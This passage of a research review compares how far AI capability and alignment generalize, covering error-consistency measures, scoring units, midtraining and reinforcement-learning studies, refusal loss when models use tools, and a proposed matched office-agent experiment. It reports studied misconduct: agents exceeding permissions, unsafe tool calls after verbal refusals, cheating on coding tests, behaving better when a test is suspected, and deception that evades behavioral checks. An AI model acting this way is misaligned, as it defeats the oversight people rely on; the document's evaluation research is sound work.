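Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct payout for a claim is $1,000. A model that always estimates $900 has a bias of $100 and no variance. A model that estimates $900 half the time and $1,100 the other half has no bias, because its average is right. Every estimate from either model is $100 off, so both have a squared error of 10,000. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

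They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether a model would accept being shut down. In most tests they drew at least thirty answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was erratic. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

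The effect of a model's size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger ones made less erratic errors on easy questions and more erratic errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was quite noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

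Failures of ability and failures of alignment can each be erratic or consistent, so the consistency of errors is not enough to tell them apart.

| | The same error every time | Different from one attempt to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model always subtracts the customer's share of the cost twice | It sometimes misreads a scanned invoice |
| Misconduct | It always discourages large claims | It occasionally invents an exclusion to end a long conversation |

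*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objects that the smaller networks in the experiment were consistently wrong because they lacked the ability, and that nobody would call them misaligned. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied in the comments that the distinction between ability and propensity was unclear, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way. That reply is fair if the aim is only to predict what failures will look like, but it doesn't help decide whether a failure should lower a model's capability score or its alignment score.

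RobertM also objected that the erratic share of error doesn't measure the total amount. Suppose an older model's error consists of 50 units of bias and 50 of variance, while a newer model's consists of 1 and 9. The erratic share has risen from 50% to 90%, even though the newer model has far less of both. The author accepted that the measure concerns only the makeup of the errors, and the researchers changed their wording to make this clearer. They also conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. But the author maintained that a high erratic share would be good news, because a model that strayed from its training would then be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal across many copies and over long periods.

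RobertM complained that the paper assumes away the possibility of deliberate deception. The author answered that a scheming model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the scheming affects the result, and in a test it may not.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding about longer reasoning may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

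The erratic share matters for scoring in any case, because repetition affects the two kinds of error differently. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. In the payout example, averaging ten answers would cut the erratic model's squared error from 10,000 to 1,000 and leave the consistent model's unchanged. Also, only erratic errors make best-of-ten and all-ten scores differ.

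The measure also needs a known right answer, since bias is the distance from it, so Hägele and colleagues could calculate only the scatter for open-ended safety questions. They also warn that if developers train a model toward the wrong objective, bias could come to make up most of its error as it improves, because the model would get better at achieving that objective.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes sorting failures more directly, by changing the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes. Suppose the insurance model read a clause that covers the burst pipe, worked through forty pages of documents, and then refused the claim. A tester could repeat the clause just before the decision. If the model now pays, it had probably lost track of the clause. If the model never saw the clause, the tester could let it ask for the full policy. If the model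 still refuses after both changes, the refusal is more likely to come from its values. The post predicts that few failures would persist after such changes, but reports no test of this.

Reminding the model of the clause may work because the model had forgotten it, or because the reminder suggests that someone is watching. In peralice's experiment, a line mentioning a benchmark changed Claude Fable 5.2's behavior, although the model had not forgotten anything. A tester could compare the reminder with an equally prominent note about an unrelated clause. If the model pays only after the reminder, forgetting is the better explanation. If the unrelated note also works, the model may have already recognized that the claim was valid.

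## Measuring how far each one generalizes

Even if the insurance company scores capability and alignment by their averages, has a perfect grader, and knows the cause of every failure, it may still be unable to say which generalized further. The two usually start from different scores, the same change of task may be a bigger shift for one than for the other, and researchers have not settled on a common unit for measuring how far each generalizes.

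### Percentage points and log-odds

After the move from furniture to insurance, the model's task success falls from 80% to 60%, and its rate of acceptable conduct falls from 99% to 97%. In percentage points, task success fell ten times as much. But the rate of wrong answers doubled, from 20% to 40%, while the rate of misconduct tripled, from 1% to 3%.

Statisticians often compare rates by their log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

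log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Capability fell from 80% to 60%, which lowered the odds from 4:1 to 1.5:1 and the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.41, a loss of 0.98. For alignment, the odds of acceptable conduct fell from 99:1 to about 32:1 and the log-odds from 4.60 to 3.48, a loss of 1.12.

| Unit | Task success, 80% → 60% | Acceptable conduct, 99% → 97% | Lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 2 | Capability |
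| Share of the original score | 25% | 2% | Capability |
| Growth in failures | 2 times | 3 times | Alignment |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.12 | Alignment, slightly |

Log-odds are useful because percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. A model that starts at 99%, for instance, can't improve by two points. But percentage points are better for planning how many staff will handle complaints, because that depends on the number of customers affected. In every hundred, 20 more will get a wrong answer and only two more will be mistreated. The log-odds result could also be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations in each setting, the standard error of the alignment loss would be about 0.37, much larger than the 0.14 difference between the two losses.

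*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured task performance and alignment failures under the same shift. It compared only how much each one changed and did not treat the two as sharing a numerical scale. That is a sensible precaution, but comparing the changes still requires choosing a unit for them.

### Floors and starting points

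Some scores are worth less than they look because a model could get part of the way by guessing. If the insurance tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing earns 25%. The usual correction subtracts this floor and rescales what is left:

(score − floor) / (100% − floor).

Correcting for guessing turns the fall from 80% to 60% into a fall from 73% to 47%, so the model has lost 36% of its skill rather than 25%. In log-odds, the corrected loss is 1.15, compared with 1.12 for alignment, which reverses the order in the last row of the table. If the model has to calculate the payout itself, guessing adds almost nothing to its score, and the score needs no correction.

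The floor for alignment is much less clear. Random output doesn't provide one, because a string of random words is neither honest nor dishonest. Another candidate is the score of a model that does nothing, but on many tests that score is perfect. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compares matched versions of the same agent tasks, some risky-looking but authorized and others routine-looking but unauthorized. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the unauthorized tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorized ones. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed 4.6% of the authorized tasks and still scored 78.7% for safety. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without the usual restrictions completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks but scored only 66.4% for safety. An incapable model's score is therefore a poor floor for alignment, because a capable model that is willing to do almost anything can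 score lower.

The company could instead use the same model before its alignment training as the floor. Suppose that version behaves acceptably in 95% of conversations, because most customers' questions give it no reason to misbehave. The corrected alignment score then falls from 80% to 40%, so the model has lost half of what alignment training added, a larger share than the 36% of its skill that it lost. But this floor may move too. If that version behaves acceptably only 90% of the time in insurance, where there is more to gain by misleading people, the corrected score falls only from 80% to 70%.

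### Distance

A change of task can be large for one property and small for the other. If the insurance documents are longer and the rules unfamiliar, the model's competence will suffer, although it may be under no more pressure to mislead anyone. If the company keeps the documents the same but starts praising the model for every claim it turns down, this puts pressure on the model's honesty without making the arithmetic harder. As with the agent that learned to visit colored spheres, the property that seems to generalize further will depend on which change the tester makes.

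Researchers can at least use a distance they can measure, such as the length of padding added to a prompt. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmless and harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, while its refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, and its refusals of harmful tasks fell from about 80% to about 40% or less.

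If alignment is measured by refusals, one model became more aligned as distance increased and the other became much less aligned. Both conclusions are doubtful, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and Grok 4 Fast was by then failing at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. The number of tokens was also an inconsistent measure of distance, since padding before the task did less damage than padding after it. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

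*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a cruder measure but applies it evenly to behavior and capability. It tests how fine-tuning changes each, using the same rule to decide whether a test falls within the subjects covered in training. Larger losses of capability tended to accompany larger changes in behavior, but the correlations for four kinds of behavior were weak, from −0.04 to −0.27.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

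Two OpenAI studies tested how far an improvement in alignment spreads, and their results were quite different. This question differs slightly from how well existing good behavior holds up when the task changes.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) concerns midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training for particular kinds of work. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems faced a choice and behaved well. They trained another on the same number of documents in which the systems behaved badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. The table lists the tests in order of how far the researchers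 judged them to be from the documents.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that had been used to create the documents | The version that read about good behavior did best and the one that read about bad behavior did worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | Smaller differences |
| Seven kinds of chat test | The two versions that read documents were similar on five, and each did better on one of the other two |
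| Tests of agents, such as whether they cheat at impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average among the three |

The effect of the documents faded with distance until it disappeared. Oddly, on every chat test, both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the one that was not. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about badly behaved AI may have helped just by making alignment more prominent.

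The study did not measure how a capability generalized over the same distance. The researchers gave all three versions a science test and a programming test, but only to check that they were equally capable. They had not taught any version a skill that the others lacked, so they had no gain in capability whose generalization they could measure.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to this comparison in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter of seven rules. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the later training examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version whose midtraining had nothing to do with the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

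They tried something similar with an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. The documents covered eight rules of the language, and the later examples demonstrated four of them. After training on those examples, models of every size tested followed the other four rules less often than before. So teaching by description also worked poorly for something much more like a skill, which suggests that the weak results for alignment may be largely due to the teaching method. The two experiments don't quite match, though, because the charter figures compare models with and without the relevant documents, while the Python figures compare the same models before and after the examples. Following an odd convention also depends partly on habit rather than ability.

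Other midtraining studies have had better results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents that discussed the developer's specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could adopt different values if their midtraining documents discussed different specifications. The method also substantially reduced misconduct by agents. Results from one study's fictional scenarios therefore can't establish how far midtraining generalizes overall.

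### Rewarding good conduct in one field

In the other OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded the model for its own conduct. They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. In their most demanding test, they replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health and rewarded good conduct in them. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

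The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 alignment tests unrelated to health, with 14 of the gains statistically significant, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points, but which gains look larger depends on the unit. The model's score rose from 94.0% to 98.3% on a set of questions about alignment, and from 13.6% to 40.0% on a test of whether it avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks. In percentage points, the second gain is about six times the first. If we treat the scores as success rates, the training removed 72% of the failures on the questions but only 31% of those on the coding tasks. In log-odds, the gains are similar, at 1.31 and 1.44.

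One version was trained for good conduct on conversations from many fields. When the researchers kept these conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the improvement disappeared, so the gains depended on the rewards and not just the subject matter. The version trained for good conduct also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for ordinary training. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement, because that version still did better on 19 of 20 tests when cases where either model refused were excluded.

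Good behavior spread much further here than in the midtraining study. The choice of tests can't fully explain the gap, because both studies included impossible coding tasks. The midtrained models read stories about other AI systems, then went through a long period of training that didn't reward good conduct. The health-trained model was rewarded for its own good behavior, and the rewards continued until the end of its training. Either difference could matter, and neither study separates their effects.

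How far the improvement generalized is also debatable. Health advice and computer programming are very different subjects, but Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests of both may draw on the same tendency to be honest. If we measure distance by trait rather than by subject, the improvement may not have generalized far.

Again, there is no matching figure for capability. The version trained on many fields gained 20.1 points on new tests of the trained traits and an average of 9.1 points on 53 independent tests, so a little under half of the gain carried over. A comparison with capability would need the same two figures for a skill. One way to get them would be to reward only accurate diagnosis, then measure how much the model improved at diagnosis and at law or engineering. The version trained on many fields also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark, but that test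 was a check for harmful side effects and doesn't show how far a skill learned in one field would spread to others.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation, then connect the same model to tools. In 2024, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) recounts that experiment and reports that all six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized.

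Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five openly available models matched requests in chat and with tools. When a model had tools, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. These figures look rather different from the overall rates because they count only requests that the model had already refused, so they can measure lost refusals but not gains in safe behavior.

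| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Made an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

For the last three models, the overall failure rate was lower with tools than in chat. This does not show that tools made them safer, because failing to refuse in words and taking a forbidden action are different failures, and a model that does nothing can again be counted as safe. Command R used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its refusals may have seemed to carry over well mainly because it used its tools so little.

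Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, used the same measure for models with and without tools. They asked 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to do what a pickpocket in a photograph is doing, and the tools let the models zoom, read text and do similar tasks. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often, by 5.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's from 38.7% to 51.3%. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one, so using tools seems to matter more than what the tools reveal. These losses are much smaller than the 2024 result might suggest, but the models still only had to answer questions, which is a smaller change than going from talking to acting.

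None of these experiments shows whether skill held up better than safety in the move from chat to tool use. Gupta and colleagues recorded whether models called tools for harmless requests, but did not run the calls to see whether they would have fulfilled the requests. Cartagena and Teixeira included legitimate requests only to check their scoring for false alarms. Takehi and colleagues cite other research in which tools improve models' understanding of images, so skill may well have risen while refusals became less reliable. Yang and colleagues measured both safety and whether agents completed authorized work, but had no chat version of the tasks for comparison.

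The missing figure could change the conclusion. A model that correctly explains how to amend a hotel booking may still click the wrong button when making the change. If its success rate fell from 90% in conversation to 70% with tools, while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 85% to 80%, alignment would have held up better whether measured in percentage points, growth in failures or log-odds.

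### Training effort

"Generalizes further" can also mean that developers get more of a property for less work. To measure this, they would have to compare how much data and computing power capabilities and alignment each need to reach a given standard in a new setting.

The amount of data needed to improve alignment depends heavily on the kind of data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that 3 million tokens of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas improved a model's behavior as much as 84 million tokens of scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. If a comparable gain in some skill took 20 million tokens, alignment would take less data than the skill when trained with the conversations and more when trained with the scenarios.

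A training token doesn't have a fixed effect on behavior either. Baines and colleagues used 190 million tokens of midtraining to teach a model in their trading world to follow the charter rather than choose the cheapest crew. When the later examples fitted both motives equally well, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. Those 164 examples came to tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times fewer than the midtraining they overrode.

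Capabilities and alignment also share much of their training. A language model learns what an insurance exclusion is and what a lie is from the same enormous collection of text, and there is no obvious way to divide that training between the two. People who think models pick up human values from this text with almost no extra training will attribute very little of it to alignment, while those who think knowing about values is different from acting on them will count only the later training, which may be small but does not always work.

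Developers also put unequal effort into training capabilities and alignment. In the beneficial-trait study, the conversations that rewarded good conduct made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning. If a model's skills carry over to insurance better than its honesty does, one reason may be that its developer did far more to train its skills in many different settings. The gap would be real and would harm customers, but it would not show that honesty generalizes less well from the same amount of training.

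*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests instead counting how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on the rest, where each proxy is a partial measure of what the developer wants. For the insurance model, the proxies might include customers' ratings, complaints and audits. This approach extends a standard theory of learning, which concerns how well a learner will do on one fixed task after seeing a sample of examples. A single fixed task is the simplest case of the extended theory, so the theory could in principle cover both capability and alignment. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the proxies the model has seen relate to those it has not, so it does not resolve Wentworth's worry that every measure may miss the same kind of deception.

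## What a fair comparison would require

An insurance company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release can hold capability and alignment to different standards without being inconsistent, because each limit reflects the harm a particular failure would do. It might allow wrong payouts in up to 5% of claims, because staff can correct them, but accept no more than one misled customer in 10,000, because a customer misled into giving up a valid claim may never come back.

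The limits don't tell the company which property generalized further. Suppose that after the move from furniture to insurance, the share of wrong payouts rises from 1.6% to 4%, and the share of customers misled rises from one in 20,000 to one in 8,000. The model still meets the limit on payouts but not the limit on misled customers, so the company should not release it. Yet both kinds of failure have become two and a half times as common, so by this measure neither property held up better. The model could also meet both limits even though its honesty had declined far more than its arithmetic, as it would if the share of customers misled had risen from one in ten million to one in 100,000.

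To find out whether capability or alignment generalizes further, researchers need to test both under the same shift, with the same statistics, search effort and grading quality.

### Conditions for a matched comparison

Researchers have to test capabilities and alignment under the same change of task, ideally in the same runs, because a change that makes the task harder may do little to test honesty. The kind of evidence should match too, so researchers who measure ability by what an agent does should not measure alignment by what the model predicts about itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to tests that describe a scenario in a few lines and ask a model what it would do. In their example, the questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy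 itself. An agent in a real office would have to work out the situation from a jumble of emails, chat messages and files, and could act rather than answer.

The best, average and worst results should all appear for both properties, since the choice of summary can create a gap by itself.

Testers would also have to search equally hard for the model's best work, worst work, best conduct and worst conduct. They usually put most of their effort into finding the best work and the worst conduct, which makes capability look better relative to alignment. The software around the model should also be the same for both measurements. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Qwen model exceeded its permissions in 61% of runs with simple tools, but in only 8% with software that separated planning from acting. Among the runs that stayed within permissions, however,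 the success rate fell from 94% to 23%. A researcher who measured ability with the simple tools and conduct with the planning software would pair the 94% success rate with the 8% violation rate, a combination that neither setup produced.

The capability and the alignment property should be about equally easy to check, and researchers should publish the grader's error rates for each, before and after the distribution shift. Permission limits work well as the alignment property because a program can check them against a log of what the agent opened, much as it can check a finished spreadsheet against the correct one.

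Researchers also need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a failure counts against ability or alignment, though people will still disagree about some cases. Tang and colleagues had two experts separately label 158 phone actions as safe, unsafe or not useful, and the experts agreed on 86.1% of them. Fixing the scoring in advance also stops researchers from choosing it after they have seen the results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, measured how closely one benchmark tracked misalignment after adjusting for capability. On the same 18 models, the association was +0.41 with one metric and −0.46 with another.

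The report should state its unit and starting point. It helps to choose tasks on which both properties start from the same score. The choice between percentage points and log-odds then cannot change which one fell further, because whichever ends lower has lost more in either unit. (Researchers who choose tasks by their scores should measure the starting point again with fresh runs, since some tasks will have scored well or badly by luck.)

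The tasks also have to be numerous and varied, because repeating a few prompts can miss failures that occur elsewhere.

The last condition is a check for evaluation awareness on both sides of the shift. Unfamiliar test software may look more artificial than the software the model trained on. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its alignment could appear to hold up only because the new setting looks fake.

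### An office agent in unfamiliar software

Suppose researchers train an agent on office tasks, such as preparing expense reports, scheduling meetings and updating customer lists. Each task comes with limits on which folders the agent may open, how much it may spend and whom it may email. The researchers then give it the same tasks in programs it has never used, with different menus, commands and file layouts. They keep the limits and their wording the same.

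Every task needs a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. To prepare an expense report, the agent might have to ask three colleagues for their receipts, or it could open the finance director's private folder, which has copies of them all. Cao and colleagues built their tasks on this pattern. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tests each task before using it by finding one run that finishes within the limits and another that breaks them and earns more than any permitted run could. Both runs matter because an agent with no permitted way to finish would have to fail or misbehave, and an agent with nothing to gain from the shortcut would have little reason to take it.

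The researchers also make a second copy of each task, in which the agent has permission to open the private folder. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses such pairs, in which the request and available actions are the same but one policy detail differs, such as whether somebody has given approval. If the agent opens the folder only when it has permission, it has evidently noticed the shortcut and respected the limit. If it never opens the folder, it may just not have found it.

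A program gives each run two separate marks, one for whether the work is complete and correct and one for whether the access log shows a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), on training computer-using agents to be both capable and safe, counts a risky task as a success only if the agent passes both kinds of check. This is sensible for training, but a combined score can't show which property declined.

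The score for respecting limits, like conditional safety in the phone study, covers only runs in which the agent got far enough to take the shortcut. The researchers publish how many runs they exclude for this reason. If they exclude many more on the unfamiliar software, they can rerun those tasks from the point where the shortcut becomes available.

Some violations will be hard to classify, because the agent may have forgotten the limit or misread it. The researchers can restore such a run to the moment before the violation and continue it in three ways: with a reminder of the limit, with an equally prominent reminder about something else, and with no change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue for experiments like this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), because reading the finished transcript alone cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from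 something that happened alongside it.

The continuation with no change checks whether the restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using tools that sometimes failed at random and a fixed program in place of a model. Restored copies that matched the recorded state exactly still departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when failures were rare, and in 20 of 24 when they were more common. The recorded state did not include the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched.

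Ten runs of each task show how much the agent varies under ordinary conditions. Teams with equal budgets then look for its true best and worst by searching for instructions and settings that make it finish more or fewer tasks, or break more or fewer limits. The researchers also repeat some of the tasks after telling the agent that it is being tested. If this improves the agent's conduct much more in one setting than in the other, evaluation awareness is probably distorting the comparison.

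### What the results could look like

The table gives four invented outcomes. In the familiar software, completion and respect for limits both start at 96% when scored by the best of ten runs, 90% by the average and 84% by the all-ten standard.

| Outcome in the unfamiliar software | Score | At least one run in ten | Average | All ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | Completion | 92% | 84% | 76% |
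| | Respect for limits | 84% | 70% | 56% |
| No gap | Completion | 88% | 78% | 68% |
| | Respect for limits | 88% | 78% | 68% |
| Reversed gap | Completion | 84% | 70% | 56% |
| | Respect for limits | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| No single answer | Completion | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| | Respect for limits | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When respect for limits really does fall further than completion, the gap shows up under all three summaries, at 8 points in the best case, 14 on average and 20 in the worst case. A tester who reported the best case for completion and the worst case for limits would get the direction right but put the gap at 24 points. The same tester would report an 8-point gap where none exists. Where completion falls further by 14 points on average, the tester would report a difference of only 4 points.

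In the last outcome, both averages fall by ten points. Completion has become erratic, so the agent still completes almost every task at least once in ten runs but completes far fewer on all ten. Its conduct has become more consistent, and it now breaks the limits every time on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest. Alignment has declined more by the best-case summary, capability has declined more by the worst-case summary, and the average shows no difference. The researchers should report all of this rather than choose one summary. The details would also help the agent's owner, who could let the agent retry failed work and keep it away from the tasks on which it always breaks the limits.

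### Tasks, runs and the size of the study

A gap in the averages could also be due to chance, either in which tasks the researchers chose or in how the agent behaved in those runs. A hierarchical model separates these two sources of error. In the framework Milletarì and Kundu published in November 2026, runs are grouped by task, and tasks are grouped by scenario, such as a shop or a bank with its own set of tools. The researcher averages the runs of each task, then the tasks in each scenario, then the scenarios, and includes the uncertainty from each step in the next.

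Running the same tasks more times cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, unlimited further runs would have reduced the standard error of the average score only from 7.3 percentage points to about 7.1.

For the office agent, the researchers can calculate how much further respect for limits fell than completion on each task, then average these figures to estimate the gap. Comparing each task with itself keeps general differences in difficulty from adding noise. With M tasks and N runs per task in each setting, the variance of the estimate again has the form

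v/M + w/(MN),

where v is now the variance of the true gap from task to task, and w is the variance that chance adds when the agent does a task once in each setting. The researchers would need a pilot study to estimate v and w. As an illustration, let both be 0.16, so that the gap on a typical task differs from the average gap by about 40 percentage points.

For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error has to be about 5/2.8, or 1.8 points.

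| Runs per task in each setting | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 2,010 |
| 2 | 754 | 3,016 |
| 5 | 603 | 6,030 |
| 10 | 553 | 11,060 |

If new tasks take little effort to write, running each task once is the most efficient way to estimate the average gap, but it provides no best or worst case. Running each task ten times provides all three and requires about 11,000 runs in total, not counting the extra copies of tasks, the searches or the awareness check. That is a large number of runs but feasible, since Cao and colleagues analyzed about 25,000.

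Published estimates of how many tasks and runs are needed vary widely because they answer different questions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that 157 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, assuming every changed result is an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with typical noise, two full runs of each agent on their 500 coding tasks are enough to detect a five-point difference. But their estimate covers only variation between runs, so it applies to those 500 tasks and not to coding in general. Repetition helps more in some tests than in others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example where extra responses to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

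When a small study finds no significant gap, there may still be one. With 200 tasks and ten runs of each, the office study could reliably detect only a gap of 8.3 points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports similar limits, from 8.3 to 10.4 points, for paired comparisons on 200 questions about videos, and warns that "no significant difference" at that sample size establishes very little. If the true gap is zero, the office study would need about 600 tasks to show that it is smaller than five points in either direction.

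All these figures apply to a single unfamiliar program or a fixed set of them. A claim about unfamiliar software in general has to allow for differences between programs. If the true gap varies between programs with a standard deviation of five points, testing eight programs leaves a standard error of 1.8 points from these differences alone, which is the whole allowance. With sixteen programs, the researchers would need about 1,085 tasks, or 21,700 runs. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) is a partial precedent. It used only file-handling tasks to set up a defense against attacks, then tested the defense on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. At most 13.3% of attacks succeeded with each kind of tool.

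### How close existing studies come

Shen's experiments are the closest to the office study. Shen trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with limited resources. One version earned rewards only for the work it did, while another also lost points for breaking a limit. Both were then tested on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which they had to release a piece of work after the rules on evidence and approval had changed partway through. Both versions completed all the work in every attempt, but the version trained only for results avoided violations in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the version that had lost points for them.

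This suggests that respect for limits can carry over well when training rewards it. Training with the penalty had produced a similar rate, 91.7%, on familiar kinds of restricted tasks. But the result depended heavily on the new task. On a task where receiving an approval created new obligations, the rate was only 62.5%, although the work was still almost perfect.

That looks like a real gap, but Shen's design allows other explanations. The work scores were so close to 100% that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a loss of ability. A small model that used an outdated approval may also have failed to notice that the rules had changed, which would be a failure of ability. The rates are averages of only 48 or 64 attempts, far too few to detect a five-point difference.

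Cao and colleagues had a much larger study, with 648 tasks and 13 models, and scored success and violations in the same runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92.3% of its runs and exceeded its permissions in 57.1%. It succeeded without a violation in 39.9%. On 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one model managed a success without a violation, so the tasks did not generally force agents to misbehave. (Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, so the rates are no guide to how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use.)

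However, nobody moved these agents from familiar to unfamiliar work, so the study measures their behavior and not how well it generalized. Models that succeeded more often also tended to break more limits, but a model that can barely use its tools has few chances to misuse them. The grading was also uneven, since a language model judged success while a program compared actions with a list of known violations. Some limits were unstated professional norms, so an agent might have lacked the information to follow them. A reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found that only 70% could be completed within the limits.

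Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how much usefulness and alignment each changed, without putting the two on one numerical scale. They rewrote questions by a fixed, reversible rule that kept the meaning, and trained models to work with the rewritten text. GPT-4.1 mini then scored 9.7 points lower on the rewritten version of one set of ordinary questions, and slightly higher on the rewritten versions of two others. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. All these figures are averages over three runs, so the difference cannot come from comparing best cases with worst cases.

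Unequal training might explain why the model's skills carried over to rewritten questions better than its refusals did. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 mini could not answer any of the rewritten questions. The training taught it to answer them but not to refuse rewritten harmful requests, and a tenth of the examples showed it complying with such requests. Li and colleagues left out those harmful examples in a separate test with Llama 3 8B. Its rate of harmful replies still rose from 1.7% to 40.3%, while its scores on ordinary questions changed by no more than three points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to work in a new form without its refusals carrying over to that form, but it does not show that refusals generalize less well than skills when both get the same training. The study also used separate questions for usefulness and harm, with only 100 in each set, and reported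 no best or worst case.

### Objections to matching

A deceptive model might behave well in every test. In the office study, it would keep to its limits in both settings, and the researchers would conclude that its alignment had generalized. A matched comparison cannot rule this out, and neither can any other test that looks only at behavior. But this kind of deception makes alignment look better than it is, so it cannot explain a result in which respect for limits fell further than ability. (A model that hid its abilities would distort the completion score instead.)

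The researchers can also test how easily an agent could hide misbehavior from their study. They could train a version of the agent to break limits only when it finds signs that nobody is keeping an access log, then ask colleagues who don't know this to run the study on it. If the colleagues notice nothing wrong, a finding that alignment held up would deserve little trust. Catching the trained version would be only modestly reassuring, because a model that learned to deceive on its own might be better at it.

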